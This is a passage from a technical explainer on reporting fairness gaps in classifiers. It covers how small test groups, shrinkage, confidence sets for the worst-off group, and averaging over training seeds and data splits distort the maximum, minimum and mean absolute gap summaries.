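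The researchers adapted Group-Balanced Conformal Prediction to predict success for about half of each group, which reversed the gap. Successful domestic students had trailed by 6 points and now led by 13, although both groups' rates had fallen steeply. A reader applying the reading rule to the maximum and minimum gaps alone would detect the reversal, because the minimum gap would change from smaller in size than the maximum to larger, but would not learn that both groups' rates had fallen.

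Some measures have a sign that shows which group is worse off. Le Quy and colleagues define a signed version of statistical parity, another name for demographic parity, as the favourable prediction rate of the non-protected group minus that of the protected group. A positive value means the protected group is at a disadvantage, and a negative value means the non-protected group is. Their measure for equalized odds is the sum of two absolute differences, so it doesn't show which group is worse off.

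Reporting each group's change separately is clearer still, because readers don't have to infer from gaps which way each group moved. On training data, Chen and colleagues found that adversarial debiasing, which penalises a model if its predictions reveal the sensitive attribute, significantly raised the unprivileged group's selection rate in 13 of 32 tasks but lowered it in 6. Reweighting raised it in 24 and lowered it in none.

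### Three or more groups

With three or more groups, the maximum and minimum gaps no longer have to balance each other, because the groups in between can make up the difference. The same maximum and minimum can therefore belong to different groups. In each row of the next table, the maximum gap is +0.04, the minimum gap is −0.06, and the gaps across all groups balance.

| Worst-off group | Group J (40%) | Group K (35%) | Group L (25%) | Mean absolute gap |
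|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | −0.06 | +0.04 | +0.04 | 0.047 |
| K | +0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | 0.040 |
| L | +0.0025 | +0.04 | −0.06 | 0.034 |

The minimum is larger in size than the maximum in every row. With two groups, this would mean that the smaller group was worst off, but here the worst-off group can be the largest, the middle or the smallest. A reader who knew the groups' shares could use the mean absolute gap to work out which it is. With more groups, many different sets of gaps fit the same three numbers.

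What remains is a limit on the worst-off group's size. The argument that limits the best-off group's share also gives, for a worst-off group with share q,

q ≤ maximum / (maximum + |minimum|).

When the minimum gap is larger in absolute value than the maximum, the worst-off group has less than half the people. The larger the minimum is relative to the maximum, the smaller that group's largest possible share. For the unconstrained neural network on the four-group version of Adult, the maximum and minimum equal-opportunity gaps were +0.0183 and −0.1587, so a group that was worst off in every run could make up at most 10 per cent of the high earners.

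That excludes white men. According to *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting*, 9,918 of the 11,687 high earners are men and 10,607 are white. Even if every high earner who is not white were a man, 8,838 of the high earners, or 76 per cent, would be white men. The limit is not enough to identify which of the other three groups was worst off. White women, for example, could make up 6 to 15 per cent of the high earners on these counts.

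White men's share also helps explain why FairGrad raised this network's average maximum gap. A group that was best off in all five FairGrad runs could have a share of at most 71 per cent, and white men's share is larger. A smaller group must therefore have been best off in at least one run, unless the test sets differed a good deal from the full dataset. This supports the explanation that a small group overtook white men, though it does not show whether the small group gained or white men lost.

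In the Ontario study, Group-Balanced Conformal Prediction reversed the order of three groups, so the worst-off group became the best off. In the calibrated model, the rate of correct predictions among successful students was 0.966 for women, 0.931 for men and 0.667 for students of unknown gender, a category of 42 people that includes non-binary students and those with missing records. Afterwards, the rates were 0.593, 0.635 and 0.722 respectively.

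The 42 students barely affect the overall rate, which must lie close to or between the rates for women and men. The minimum gap was therefore between about −0.26 and −0.30 before the intervention, and no wider than about −0.04 afterwards. It narrowed almost entirely because the rates for women and men fell, by 37 and 30 percentage points respectively. For the group that had been worst off, the rates and group size imply that the model correctly identified 12 of 18 successful students before the intervention and 13 after.

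## How small test groups distort the three numbers

The calculations up to this point treat each group's rate as exact, but a test set is only a sample of the people a classifier will serve. Another 50 members of group D would probably not have given exactly 35 correct predictions again. The typical size of this chance deviation is the standard error. For a group with a true rate of a and n people in the test set, it equals

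√(a(1 − a)/n).

In the four-group example, A's accuracy of 0.86 comes from 500 people and has a standard error of 0.016, while D's accuracy of 0.70 comes from 50 people and has a standard error of 0.065. The 95 per cent confidence interval for D runs from about 0.57 to 0.83, which barely excludes the overall accuracy of 0.834. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people.

Equal opportunity makes the groups even smaller, because only people with the desirable label count. By the counts given earlier, Adult has 1,080 high earners who are not white. If a fifth of the data is held out for testing, about 216 of them are in the test set, so the smaller of the two gender groups has at most 108 people. At a true positive rate of 0.5, the standard error of that group's rate is at least 0.048. FairGrad's average minimum gap for neural networks on the four-group version of Adult was −0.0731,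 which would be only about one and a half standard errors for such a group in a single run.

### Why chance widens the gaps

Errors in a group's measured rate are about as likely to make the group look better as worse, and they average out to zero over many possible test sets. Errors in the three summaries do not average out this way. The proof for the mean absolute gap takes three steps. Let X be a group's observed gap, and let E[X] be its average over all possible test sets with the same group sizes, which equals the true gap.

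1. Neither a number nor its negative is ever greater than its absolute value, so X ≤ |X| and −X ≤ |X|.
2. Averaging both sides over the possible test sets gives E[X] ≤ E|X| and −E[X] ≤ E|X|.
3. One of E[X] and −E[X] is the size of the true gap, so |E[X]| ≤ E|X|.

On average, the observed gap is therefore at least as wide as the true gap. This holds for every group, so it also holds for the mean over groups. It follows from Jensen's inequality, which applies to convex functions such as the absolute value. Lum and colleagues use this inequality to prove that the mean absolute deviation is biased upward.

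The two sides are equal only if chance never changes the sign of the gap, so the bias depends on the size of the true gap relative to the noise. The table gives the expected size of an observed gap when its errors are normally distributed.

| True gap, in standard errors | Expected observed size | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

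When there is no true gap, noise still makes the measured gap average 0.8 standard errors. This inflation nearly disappears once the true gap reaches two standard errors, so noise makes a nearly fair classifier look worse than it is but barely changes the score of a very unfair one.

In any test set, the maximum gap is at least as high as the observed gap of the group that is truly best off. This also holds when both are averaged over test sets, so the expected maximum is at least the true maximum. By the same argument with the signs reversed, the expected minimum is at most the true minimum. The extremes reflect luck as well as performance, because a group whose test members happen to be easy cases is more likely to have the maximum gap, and a group with hard cases is more likely to have the minimum.

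### A hundred equally served groups

Suppose a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time for each of 100 groups, and the test set has 50 people from each. The standard error of each group's measured accuracy is √(0.80 × 0.20/50), or about 0.057. No group is disadvantaged, so all three summaries should be zero.

The expected mean absolute gap is about 0.8 standard errors, or 0.045. The expected minimum gap is −c × 0.057, where c is a constant that depends on the number of groups. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, give its formula for k groups with normally distributed errors:

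c = k ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(k−1) dz.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. The integral is the expected highest of k such values, and the expected lowest is its negative. The expected highest is 0.564 for two groups, 1.029 for four, 1.163 for five and about 2.51 for 100. With 100 groups, the expected minimum gap is therefore −0.14, and the worst-off group would appear to have an accuracy of about 0.66 and the best-off group about 0.94.

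(The normal approximation is slightly off at the extremes. Exact binomial probabilities put the expected minimum at about −0.15 and the maximum at about +0.13, because rates have more room to fall below 0.80 than to rise above it.)

Fewer groups would shrink the illusion. The next table keeps the 5,000 people and the accuracy of 0.80 but divides the people differently.

| Groups | People in each | Standard error | Expected mean absolute gap | Expected minimum gap |
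|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.008 | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.009 | −0.015 |
| 20 | 250 | 0.025 | 0.020 | −0.047 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.057 | 0.045 | −0.142 |

Going from 5 groups to 100 multiplies the mean absolute gap by five and the minimum gap by almost ten. Smaller groups make both numbers worse, but the minimum also gets worse because, with more groups, at least one is more likely to do badly by chance.

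The four-group example has far less noise. If all four groups had a true accuracy of 0.834, chance alone would still produce an expected mean absolute gap of about 0.022, compared with the observed 0.055. Nearly half of that 0.022 comes from group D, which has 5 per cent of the people.

### Correcting the bias

Lum and colleagues used simulations to test six summaries. Four were listed earlier, including the mean absolute deviation. The other two are the variance of the group rates and the generalised entropy index, an inequality measure from economics. They split 5,000 simulated people equally into 5 to 150 groups, spaced the groups' true rates evenly between a lower limit and 0.9, and averaged the results over 1,000 simulations of each setting.

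All six summaries came out too high, and the bias grew with the number of groups. It appeared even when the lower limit was 0.9, which gave every group the same true rate. A developer who compares a model's disparities across 15 age groups and 40 languages could therefore conclude that language is the bigger problem when the true disparities are equal. Lum and colleagues point out that this pattern depends on dividing people evenly among the groups. An attribute with few groups can have the larger bias if some of those groups are tiny.

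The variance has an advantage over the other summaries because its bias has an exact formula:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

In the example with 100 groups, the squared standard error is 0.0032 for every group, so the observed variance averages 0.0032 although the true variance is zero. To correct for this, an analyst can estimate the standard errors from the data and subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance, a method William Cochran introduced in 1954. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

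A corrected estimate still needs an interval around it, and the usual way of getting one brings the bias back. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the test set, with replacement, and recomputes the estimate for each. The new samples contain the chance errors of the original test set plus fresh errors from the redrawing. For a group with true rate a, the variance of the redrawn rate is

2a(1 − a)/n − a(1 − a)/n²,

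which is nearly twice the original sampling variance. In the example it is 0.0063, so subtracting 0.0032 leaves an apparent variance of about 0.003 where there is none. Lum and colleagues' double-corrected estimator subtracts an estimate of the full amount from each bootstrap result.

A set of 1,000 simulations with 100 groups measured how often a 95 per cent bootstrap interval contained the true variance. "Unequal" group sizes range from 10 to 90 people, and "unequal" accuracies from 0.1 to 0.9.

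| Group sizes | True accuracies | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 each | All 0.80 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | All 0.80 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| 50 each | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

In the 2,000 simulations where all groups were equal, the uncorrected interval never contained the true value, so an analyst using it would have reported a statistically significant disparity every time. The double-corrected intervals contained the true value close to the intended 95 per cent of the time, or more often.

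The correction also changes a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on Adult, with 30 per cent of the people held out for testing. The smallest of their eight age groups made up 0.1 per cent of the test set, or about 15 people, and only the high earners among them count towards the group's true positive rate. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities in true positive rates between races and between age groups. The double-corrected intervals included zero for both attributes, so the data cannot rule out equal rates, but they don't establish them either, since a group of 15 could be badly served without the test detecting it.

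The variance can help an analyst decide whether rates differ at all, but it doesn't show which groups have higher or lower rates. Estimating the minimum gap requires better estimates of each group's rate.

### Borrowing information from other groups

Small groups are easier to evaluate if an analyst also uses data from the other groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of doing this on hospital records of diabetes patients. Each test set had 5,000 patients in 32 groups defined by race, age and gender. Eight of these groups had fewer than ten patients, and one of the eight, Hispanic women over 80, had only six.

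Two of the methods, James-Stein and empirical Bayes estimation, are classical forms of shrinkage, which moves each group's observed rate towards the average. In empirical Bayes estimation, the fraction of a group's distance from the average that survives is

τ²/(τ² + s²),

where s is the group's standard error and τ² is the estimated variance of the true rates. A large group keeps most of its distance and a small one loses much of it. With Herlihy and colleagues' formulas, the four-group example gives τ = 0.045. Group D keeps 42 per cent of its distance, and its estimated accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.76. D remains the worst-off group, but its gap narrows from −0.134 to −0.070. (Four groups are too few to estimate τ well, so the figures are only an illustration.) For the 100 equally served groups, τ² would come out close to zero and nearly all the apparent gaps would vanish.

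Herlihy and colleagues propose a regression that predicts a group's rate from race, age and gender, with an extra term for each combination. A penalty keeps the terms small unless the data support larger ones. Without the penalty, the estimates are the raw rates, and with a very strong penalty, every group gets the same estimate. They choose the penalty's strength by testing predictions on held-out parts of the data.

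They treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the full population and drew 20 test sets from it, so they could compare each estimate with the true rate. All three methods were much more accurate than the raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression tended to do best on those groups, and its confidence intervals were up to 20 per cent narrower than the standard ones but missed the true rate no more often.

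These methods improve accuracy by introducing some bias. If a small group really is served far worse than the rest, shrinkage will understate its shortfall, even though the minimum gap is meant to identify that group. A careful report therefore gives the raw minimum alongside the shrunken one, even though the raw minimum exaggerates the shortfall on average.

### Which group is really worst off?

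An analyst can first test whether any group is worse off than chance would explain by randomly shuffling the group labels thousands of times and recomputing the minimum gap each time. The results show how low the minimum falls when group membership is unrelated to accuracy. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, uses 5,000 such shuffles to test the largest difference between any two groups. In the four-group example, about 1 per cent of shuffles would give a minimum gap of −0.134 or lower, so equal accuracy across groups is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

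Identifying the worst-off group is harder. One solution is a confidence set, a list of groups that has a 95 per cent chance of including the true worst-off group. A group stays on the list unless some other group's rate is significantly lower. In the four-group example, each group is compared with three others, so a cautious analyst would remove a group only if another's rate was at least 2.13 standard errors lower.

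| Group | Accuracy | How far D is below it | In standard errors | Could be worst off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.40 | No |
| B | 0.84 | 0.14 | 2.05 | Yes |
| C | 0.78 | 0.08 | 1.09 | Yes |
| D | 0.70 | – | – | Yes |

The data rule out only A as the worst-off group. B remains possible by a narrow margin, but C is a serious candidate, so naming D as the worst-off in a published table without comment would overstate the evidence.

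Statisticians have developed sharper versions of this idea. *csranks* (2024), an R package, builds confidence sets for ranks from the differences between pairs of groups, and can return a set that covers, say, the three worst groups. Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, test each candidate for the lowest mean in turn, and their tests remain valid when candidates tie or there are very many of them. Their method assumes that every observation includes a measurement for every candidate, so it would suit comparing several models on the same people better than comparing groups made up of different people.

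Many audits only have to identify the groups that fall too far short, not the single worst group. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), by Cherian and Candès, simultaneously bounds many groups' signed disparities from a target. If the target is the overall accuracy, each disparity is the group's signed gap. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) flags groups whose disadvantage exceeds a tolerance, while limiting the expected proportion of false flags. Both methods keep the direction of the gap, which is lost in the corrected variance.

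A simpler clue is whether the same group comes last every time. Octadion and colleagues examined image classifiers that return a set of possible labels, calibrated so that the set should contain the true label 90 per cent of the time. For each group, they measured coverage, the fraction of images whose set contains the true label. They used two datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds, each with four groups. Waterbirds combines types of bird with backgrounds of land or water.

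In one Waterbirds experiment, an ordinary model with one calibration threshold for all groups covered 89 per cent of all images but only 51 per cent of waterbirds on land. Across the experiments with ordinary models, a single group had the lowest coverage in 85 to 100 per cent of evaluations.

When each group had its own threshold, the group that was most often worst was worst in only 30 to 41 per cent of evaluations, including those of models trained in other ways. By chance, each of four groups would be worst 25 per cent of the time. Yet the lowest group coverage, averaged within each of the eight combinations of dataset and image model, was between 0.856 and 0.884. This looks like a failure to reach 0.90, although the average coverage over the groups was 0.9024.

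To find out how much of the shortfall was real, Octadion and colleagues simulated a procedure that gives every group the promised coverage.

| Dataset | Lowest coverage, observed | Lowest coverage, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.8660 | 0.8702 |
| CelebA | 0.8799 | 0.8847 |

Chance therefore accounts for all but at most 0.005 of the shortfall from 0.90. In another simulation of a valid procedure, the expected lowest coverage was 0.842 when the two smallest groups had 13 calibration images each and 0.880 when they had 250 each. Anyone with the group sizes can run such a simulation, and its result is a much better benchmark for the minimum than the 0.90 target.

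A group that often comes last across repeated splits of one dataset may not be the worst-off group. The splits reuse the same images, so a group whose images happen to be unusually hard will keep coming last. Variation between training runs also affects how often each group comes last. A group that rarely comes last twice in a row is unlikely to be the worst off, but even if a group always comes last, its result still needs a confidence interval based on the number of different people or images tested.

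### Averaging the lowest few groups

The noise in a minimum also causes trouble when developers use it to choose between models. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) created image datasets with an adjustable number of groups, from 4 to 144. Each group combines a subject, such as a bird species, with a visual style, such as a type of painting. On some of the smaller datasets, worst-group accuracy fell almost to zero as the number of groups increased, although overall accuracy stayed relatively high.

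They explain part of this by the statistics of minimums, using a rough formula that puts the expected minimum of k equally good groups √(2 log k) standard deviations below their mean. For normally distributed rates, this is an upper limit on the drop. For 100 groups, the formula gives 3.03 standard deviations and the exact integral gives 2.51. For four groups, the figures are 1.67 and 1.03. They also say that, noise aside, a larger set of groups is more likely to include one that is truly hard to classify.

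Their remedy is to choose a model's settings by the average accuracy of the M worst groups on validation data, but still judge the final model by its single worst group. The table shows the worst group's test accuracy, in per cent, for three ways of choosing the settings with 64 groups.

| Dataset | Chosen by overall accuracy | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
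| Airplanes | 19.84 | 21.46 | 22.73 |
| Birds | 85.33 | 84.17 | 94.16 |
| Dogs | 31.15 | 34.86 | 34.34 |
| Plants | 64.33 | 59.53 | 66.87 |
| Aerial images | 56.86 | 55.52 | 59.05 |
| Textures | 5.42 | 4.30 | 6.63 |

Choosing by the average of the three worst groups gave the best result on five of the six datasets, though its lead on Airplanes is well within the margin of error. On four datasets, choosing by overall accuracy gave better worst-group accuracy than choosing by worst-group accuracy itself. With 16 groups, the evidence for using the three-group average is weaker, since it gave the best result on only two of the six datasets.

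The average of the three lowest gaps is steadier than the minimum, but it is still biased. For the 100 equally served groups, it would be about −0.12, compared with −0.14 for the minimum. Because this average combines several groups, it cannot replace the minimum gap in a report about the worst-off group.

### Dropping small groups or keeping them

Excluding small groups is the quickest way to remove the noise they cause. If an analyst drops D from the four-group example, the overall accuracy becomes 799/950, or 0.841, and the minimum gap becomes C's −0.061, so the classifier looks more than twice as fair as before. Herlihy and colleagues observe that analysts often exclude small groups or merge them into a category such as "other".

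In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue against both this and the milder practice of giving small groups less weight. One requirement they propose, minimal justice, is that the standard of fairness should be no lower for some groups than for others. A rule by Kearns and colleagues violates this requirement because it multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the people before comparing the result with a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group with less than 1 per cent of the people passes even if the classifier is wrong about everyone in it.

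They also object that weighting gaps by group size can reward developers for leaving a group undersampled. Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 0.15 for a group and 0.85 overall. If the group makes up 1 per cent of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007. If researchers collect more data from the group until it makes up 20 per cent, and both accuracies stay the same, the weighted gap rises to 0.14. (The paper prints 0.014, apparently by mistake.) Dropping groups below a minimum size creates the same incentive.

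Keeping every group and using its measured rate unadjusted doesn't solve the problem either, because a group of one person can only have an accuracy of 0 or 1. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups from a modest list of attributes relevant in Europe, so a test set of 5,000 people would average fewer than two per group.

They propose keeping all the groups but judging each by a confidence bound. The "optimist's" measure is the lowest upper bound of any group, and the "pessimist's" is the lowest lower bound. The bounds are 1.64 standard errors above and below each group's estimate. In the four-group example, D determines both measures. The third column is calculated as if the test set had 500 members of D and the classifier was right about the same proportion of them.

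| Measure | D has 50 people | D has 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist's | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Pessimist's | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Under the optimist's measure, a classifier counts as good enough until the data prove otherwise, so more data can lower its score. The pessimist's measure rewards collecting data on the small group, because the developer must prove that the classifier is good enough. In experiments on 18 datasets, both measures tended to rise with more data because the additional training examples also improved the models. More data does not improve a finished classifier, so the pessimist's measure creates better incentives when auditing one.

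However, the bounds fail for the smallest groups. If a group has two people and the classifier is right about both, the estimated standard error is zero, so the pessimistic bound is 1, a perfect score. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) addresses such sparse groups by combining Bayesian modelling with mathematical limits on how far a sample estimate can be from the true value.

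KAISEN flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and reports how large a difference the data could have detected. A flag does not count as evidence that the group is well served. This approach seems best for groups of a few people, provided the published table still includes the flagged groups and their sizes. For groups of a few dozen or more, an interval is more informative than a flag.

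The lasting remedy is to test more people from the small groups. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) recommends calculating how many are needed before the audit. As a rough guide, if accuracy for everyone else is precisely known to be 0.80, a standard test needs about 140 people from a group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the group's accuracy is lower when it is 0.70, and about 530 when it is 0.75. If the audit covers 100 groups and adjusts for the number of tests, detecting even the ten-point shortfall takes more than 300 people from the group.

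## What averaging over repeated runs does to the three numbers

Chance affects training as well as testing. The same method can produce a different model each time it runs on the same data, so researchers often repeat an experiment with several random seeds (numbers that fix the computer's random choices) and publish averages. Every group then has one signed gap per run. A researcher can reduce these gaps to three numbers in either of two orders:

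- summarise first, by computing the mean absolute, maximum and minimum gaps within each run and then averaging each of these per-run summaries over the runs;
- average first, by averaging each group's signed gap over the runs and then computing the three summaries from the group averages.

The order doesn't affect overall accuracy, but it can greatly change all three gap summaries. The table shows two hypothetical methods, each with three groups of equal size and three runs.

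| Method | Group | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 1 | B | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| 1 | C | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| 2 | A | −0.06 | +0.03 | +0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | B | +0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | C | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.06 | 0 |

Every run of either method has a mean absolute gap of 0.04, a maximum gap of +0.03 and a minimum gap of −0.06. A paper that calculates these numbers for each run and then averages them would therefore report the same three numbers for both methods, each with a standard deviation of zero. Averaging each group's gap across runs first leaves method 1's numbers unchanged, because group A is worst off in every run, but makes all three zero for method 2, because a different group is worst off each time.

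### Why summarising first never gives narrower gaps

Write gₖᵣ for the signed gap of group k in run r, and ḡₖ for that group's average over R runs. Within a run, no group's gap is above the maximum for that run, so

gₖᵣ ≤ maxⱼ gⱼᵣ.

Averaging both sides over the runs gives

ḡₖ ≤ (1/R) Σᵣ maxⱼ gⱼᵣ.

This holds for every group, including the one with the highest average gap, so the average of the maximums is never lower than the maximum of the averages. With the inequalities reversed, the same argument shows that the average of the minimums is never higher than the minimum of the averages. For the mean absolute gap, the earlier argument about test-set noise applies to runs too, so the size of a group's average gap is never more than the average size of its gaps:

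|ḡₖ| ≤ (1/R) Σᵣ |gₖᵣ|.

Averaging this over the groups gives the result.

The two maximums are equal only if the same group has the highest gap in every run, counting ties, and the two minimums are equal only if the same group has the lowest gap in every run. The two mean absolute gaps are equal only if no group's gap changes sign between runs. With two groups, each of these conditions means that neither group leads in one run and trails in another.

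The distance between the two minimums is therefore a useful measure of how much the worst-off group changes. It is zero for method 1 and 0.06 for method 2. Readers could calculate it if a paper published every group's gap in every run, which is only ten numbers for two genders and five runs.

### Which question each order answers

Summarising each run before averaging describes the typical disparity of one trained model. Every model trained with method 2 has a group six percentage points below the overall rate, so a reported gap of zero would not describe any model an organisation could deploy using that method.

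Averaging first measures the systematic disadvantage of a named group, so it is the more useful order for finding the cause of a disparity. More data on group A might improve method 1, but the results for method 2 do not point to any group that needs more data. The distinction also matters to an organisation that retrains regularly, because method 1 would leave the shortfall with group A every time, while method 2 would spread it over all three groups.

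Averaging first also describes a deployed classifier when it draws one of several models at random for each person. Its expected rate for a group is the average of the models' rates, so its expected gaps are averages too. The Reduction baseline searches for a distribution over models to draw from, rather than a single model.

Test-set noise also affects the two orders differently. In the earlier example of 100 equally served groups, noise alone produced an expected minimum gap of −0.14. Summarising first would keep it at −0.14 regardless of the number of runs. Averaging first over 25 runs, each with new test people, would shrink it to about −0.03. If all the runs use the same test set, neither order removes the noise from that set.

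### FairBatch on Adult

With two groups, published averages can sometimes show that a gap changed direction between runs. For the linear model trained with FairBatch on Adult, Maheshwari and Perrot report equal-opportunity gaps of +0.0225 and −0.0166. These figures would imply that women make up 0.0166/0.0391, or 42 per cent, of the high earners if women had led in every run, and 58 per cent if they had trailed in every run. Their actual share is about 15 per cent, so women must have led in some runs and trailed in others. The figures also show that the maximum and minimum were taken in each run and then averaged, because averaging each group's gap first would have kept the two sizes close to a ratio of 15 to 85.

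The two-group equations used earlier for FairGrad turn these gaps into average leads. The women's and men's leads add up to 0.0225 + 0.0166, or 0.0391, and differ by 0.0059/(1 − 2 × 0.15), or 0.0084. Women's lead is therefore about 0.024 and men's about 0.015, each averaged over all five runs and counted as zero in runs where that group trails. (This treats women's share as the same in every run, although it varies a little between test sets.)

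Women's average lead is therefore only 0.0084, counting runs in which they trail as negative. This lead splits into gaps of 0.85 × 0.0084 for women and −0.15 × 0.0084 for men, which give the second row below. Both means include the two empty cells.

| Order | Mean absolute gap | Maximum gap | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise first (published) | 0.0098 | +0.0225 | −0.0166 |
| Average first (inferred) | 0.002 | +0.007 | −0.001 |

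With FairBatch, the two genders' rates differed by an average of 3.9 percentage points per run, regardless of direction, compared with 10.5 points for the unconstrained model. FairBatch shows little sign of systematically disadvantaging either gender in these five runs. But someone who trains a single model with it should expect a noticeable difference and cannot know in advance which gender it will favour.

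Much of that difference may come from the test sets. A test set with a fifth of Adult's 45,222 people has about 9,040. Roughly a quarter of them are high earners, of whom about 340 are women. If the model recognises around half of the high earners of each gender, the standard error is about 0.027 for the women's rate, 0.011 for the men's and 0.029 for the difference. A model that served both genders equally well would then show an average absolute difference of about 0.8 × 0.029, or 2.3 points. Readers cannot separate this noise from real changes in the model using the published row.

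### Reading the standard deviation

Maheshwari and Perrot give FairBatch's minimum gap as −0.0166 ± 0.0241. The 0.0241 is the standard deviation over the five runs, which measures how far individual runs typically fall from their average. The interval isn't a range of plausible values, because its upper end is +0.0075 and a minimum gap cannot be above zero.

A standard deviation larger than the average does reveal something about the worst run. Let the average minimum gap have size m and let the standard deviation be s. If s was calculated by dividing by four, the average of the five squared gaps is m² + 0.8s². That average cannot exceed the size of the widest gap times m, because each squared gap is at most the widest gap times the gap itself. The widest of the five minimum gaps must therefore have a size of at least

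m + 0.8s²/m.

(Dividing by five instead would make the limit even wider.) The next table applies this to three rows of the FairGrad paper under equal opportunity.

| Dataset and model | Published minimum gap | Lowest run was at or below |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, two groups, FairBatch, linear | −0.0166 ± 0.0241 | −0.045 |
| Adult, four groups, FairGrad, linear | −0.0679 ± 0.0808 | −0.145 |
| Adult, four groups, FairGrad, neural network | −0.0731 ± 0.0543 | −0.105 |

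In at least one FairBatch run, then, the worst-off gender was at least 4.5 points below the overall rate. That gender must have been women, because men could be that far below only if women led them by 30 points, far more than the average maximum gap allows. Women therefore trailed men by at least 5 points in that run, about half their shortfall in the unconstrained model. For the linear FairGrad model with four groups, some group was at least 14.5 points behind in one run, although the average was less than half of that.

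The uncertainty of an average is smaller than the spread of the runs. It is usually estimated by the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here √5. For FairBatch's minimum, the standard error is about 0.011. But the formula assumes independent runs, and these five all use the same dataset. Two randomly drawn test sets share about a fifth of their people, and two training sets share about 60 per cent of their examples.

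Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. For normally distributed results, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. A method whose observed standard deviation is half that of another after five runs may therefore not be more stable.

Each "run" in these tables is also a model selected from several candidates. For FairGrad, FairBatch and the unconstrained model, Maheshwari and Perrot trained with six combinations of settings per seed and kept the models from the last five epochs (passes through the training data). They then chose one of the resulting 30 models by its validation results. The published spread is therefore the spread across selected models, and it could be different for models trained once with fixed settings.

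The standard deviation of a per-run summary does not show whether the same group was worst off in every run. In the three-group example, it is zero for both methods. The standard deviation of each group's own gap would distinguish the two methods, because it is zero for every group in method 1 and 0.052 for every group in method 2.

### What changes between runs

Runs can differ in the people in the test set, in how the model trains, and even in the predictions a finished model gives. The meaning of a "±" depends on which of these the researcher lets vary.

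On Adult, each of Maheshwari and Perrot's five seeds changes both the training process and the split into training, validation and test sets, so the standard deviations reflect both. On their Twitter dataset, the split is fixed, so the standard deviations reflect only training, although they look the same in the tables. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) also uses one seed for both the split and the model's starting values in its tests on two small datasets of survival times. Strengthening the fairness method improved its average fairness score on both datasets, but the predictive results were less steady. Because one seed controls both sources of variation, we can't tell from the spread how much of this unsteadiness came from the split.

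El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, took the other approach and trained four versions of a model that identifies alleged human rights violations in court cases, all with the same five seeds and the official split. This makes it easier to attribute a difference to the fairness method, which did not reduce demographic disparity here. But every run uses the same 1,000 test cases. Only five of them concern Article 9, on freedom of religion, and more seeds would not make those five more representative.

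To see what a fixed split leaves out, suppose a group's gap varies with a standard deviation of 0.03 because of the choice of split and, independently, with a standard deviation of 0.02 because of randomness in training.

| Design | Formula | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| One run | √(0.03² + 0.02²) | 0.036 |
| Five seeds, one split | √(0.03² + 0.02²/5) | 0.031 |
| Five seeds, five independent splits | √((0.03² + 0.02²)/5) | 0.016 |

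When all five runs use the same split, their average is barely more accurate than a single run, because they all share the error from that split. The published standard deviation would be only about 0.02 because it leaves out this shared error. A researcher can separate the error due to the split from the error due to the seed, for example by training with each of five seeds on each of five splits.

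Some fairness methods also make random decisions after training. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied Fairlearn's `ThresholdOptimizer`, which adjusts a finished model's decision thresholds for each group, and got different results from runs that should have been identical. He had fixed the seeds of the underlying classifiers, but not the separate seed the method uses to choose between thresholds at random when it makes a prediction. Setting that seed in all 22 places where his code made such predictions solved the problem.

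Fixing that seed makes a result repeatable, but the result still reflects only one draw. Suppose such a method decides by coin toss for 20 of the 50 people in group D. The number selected then has a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.2 people, which is 4.5 percentage points of D's selection rate. An analyst can avoid this noise by adding up each person's probability of selection instead of drawing decisions. This is equivalent to averaging first, so it shows the method's systematic effect on each group but not the disparity in a particular set of decisions.

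Training with a fixed seed does not always produce the same model. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* compared training runs with identical data, settings, software, hardware and seeds, and found that fairness still varied by up to 12.6 per cent because of the way the software performs its calculations. The study covered 22 fairness methods and five baselines.

### How much the training seed can matter

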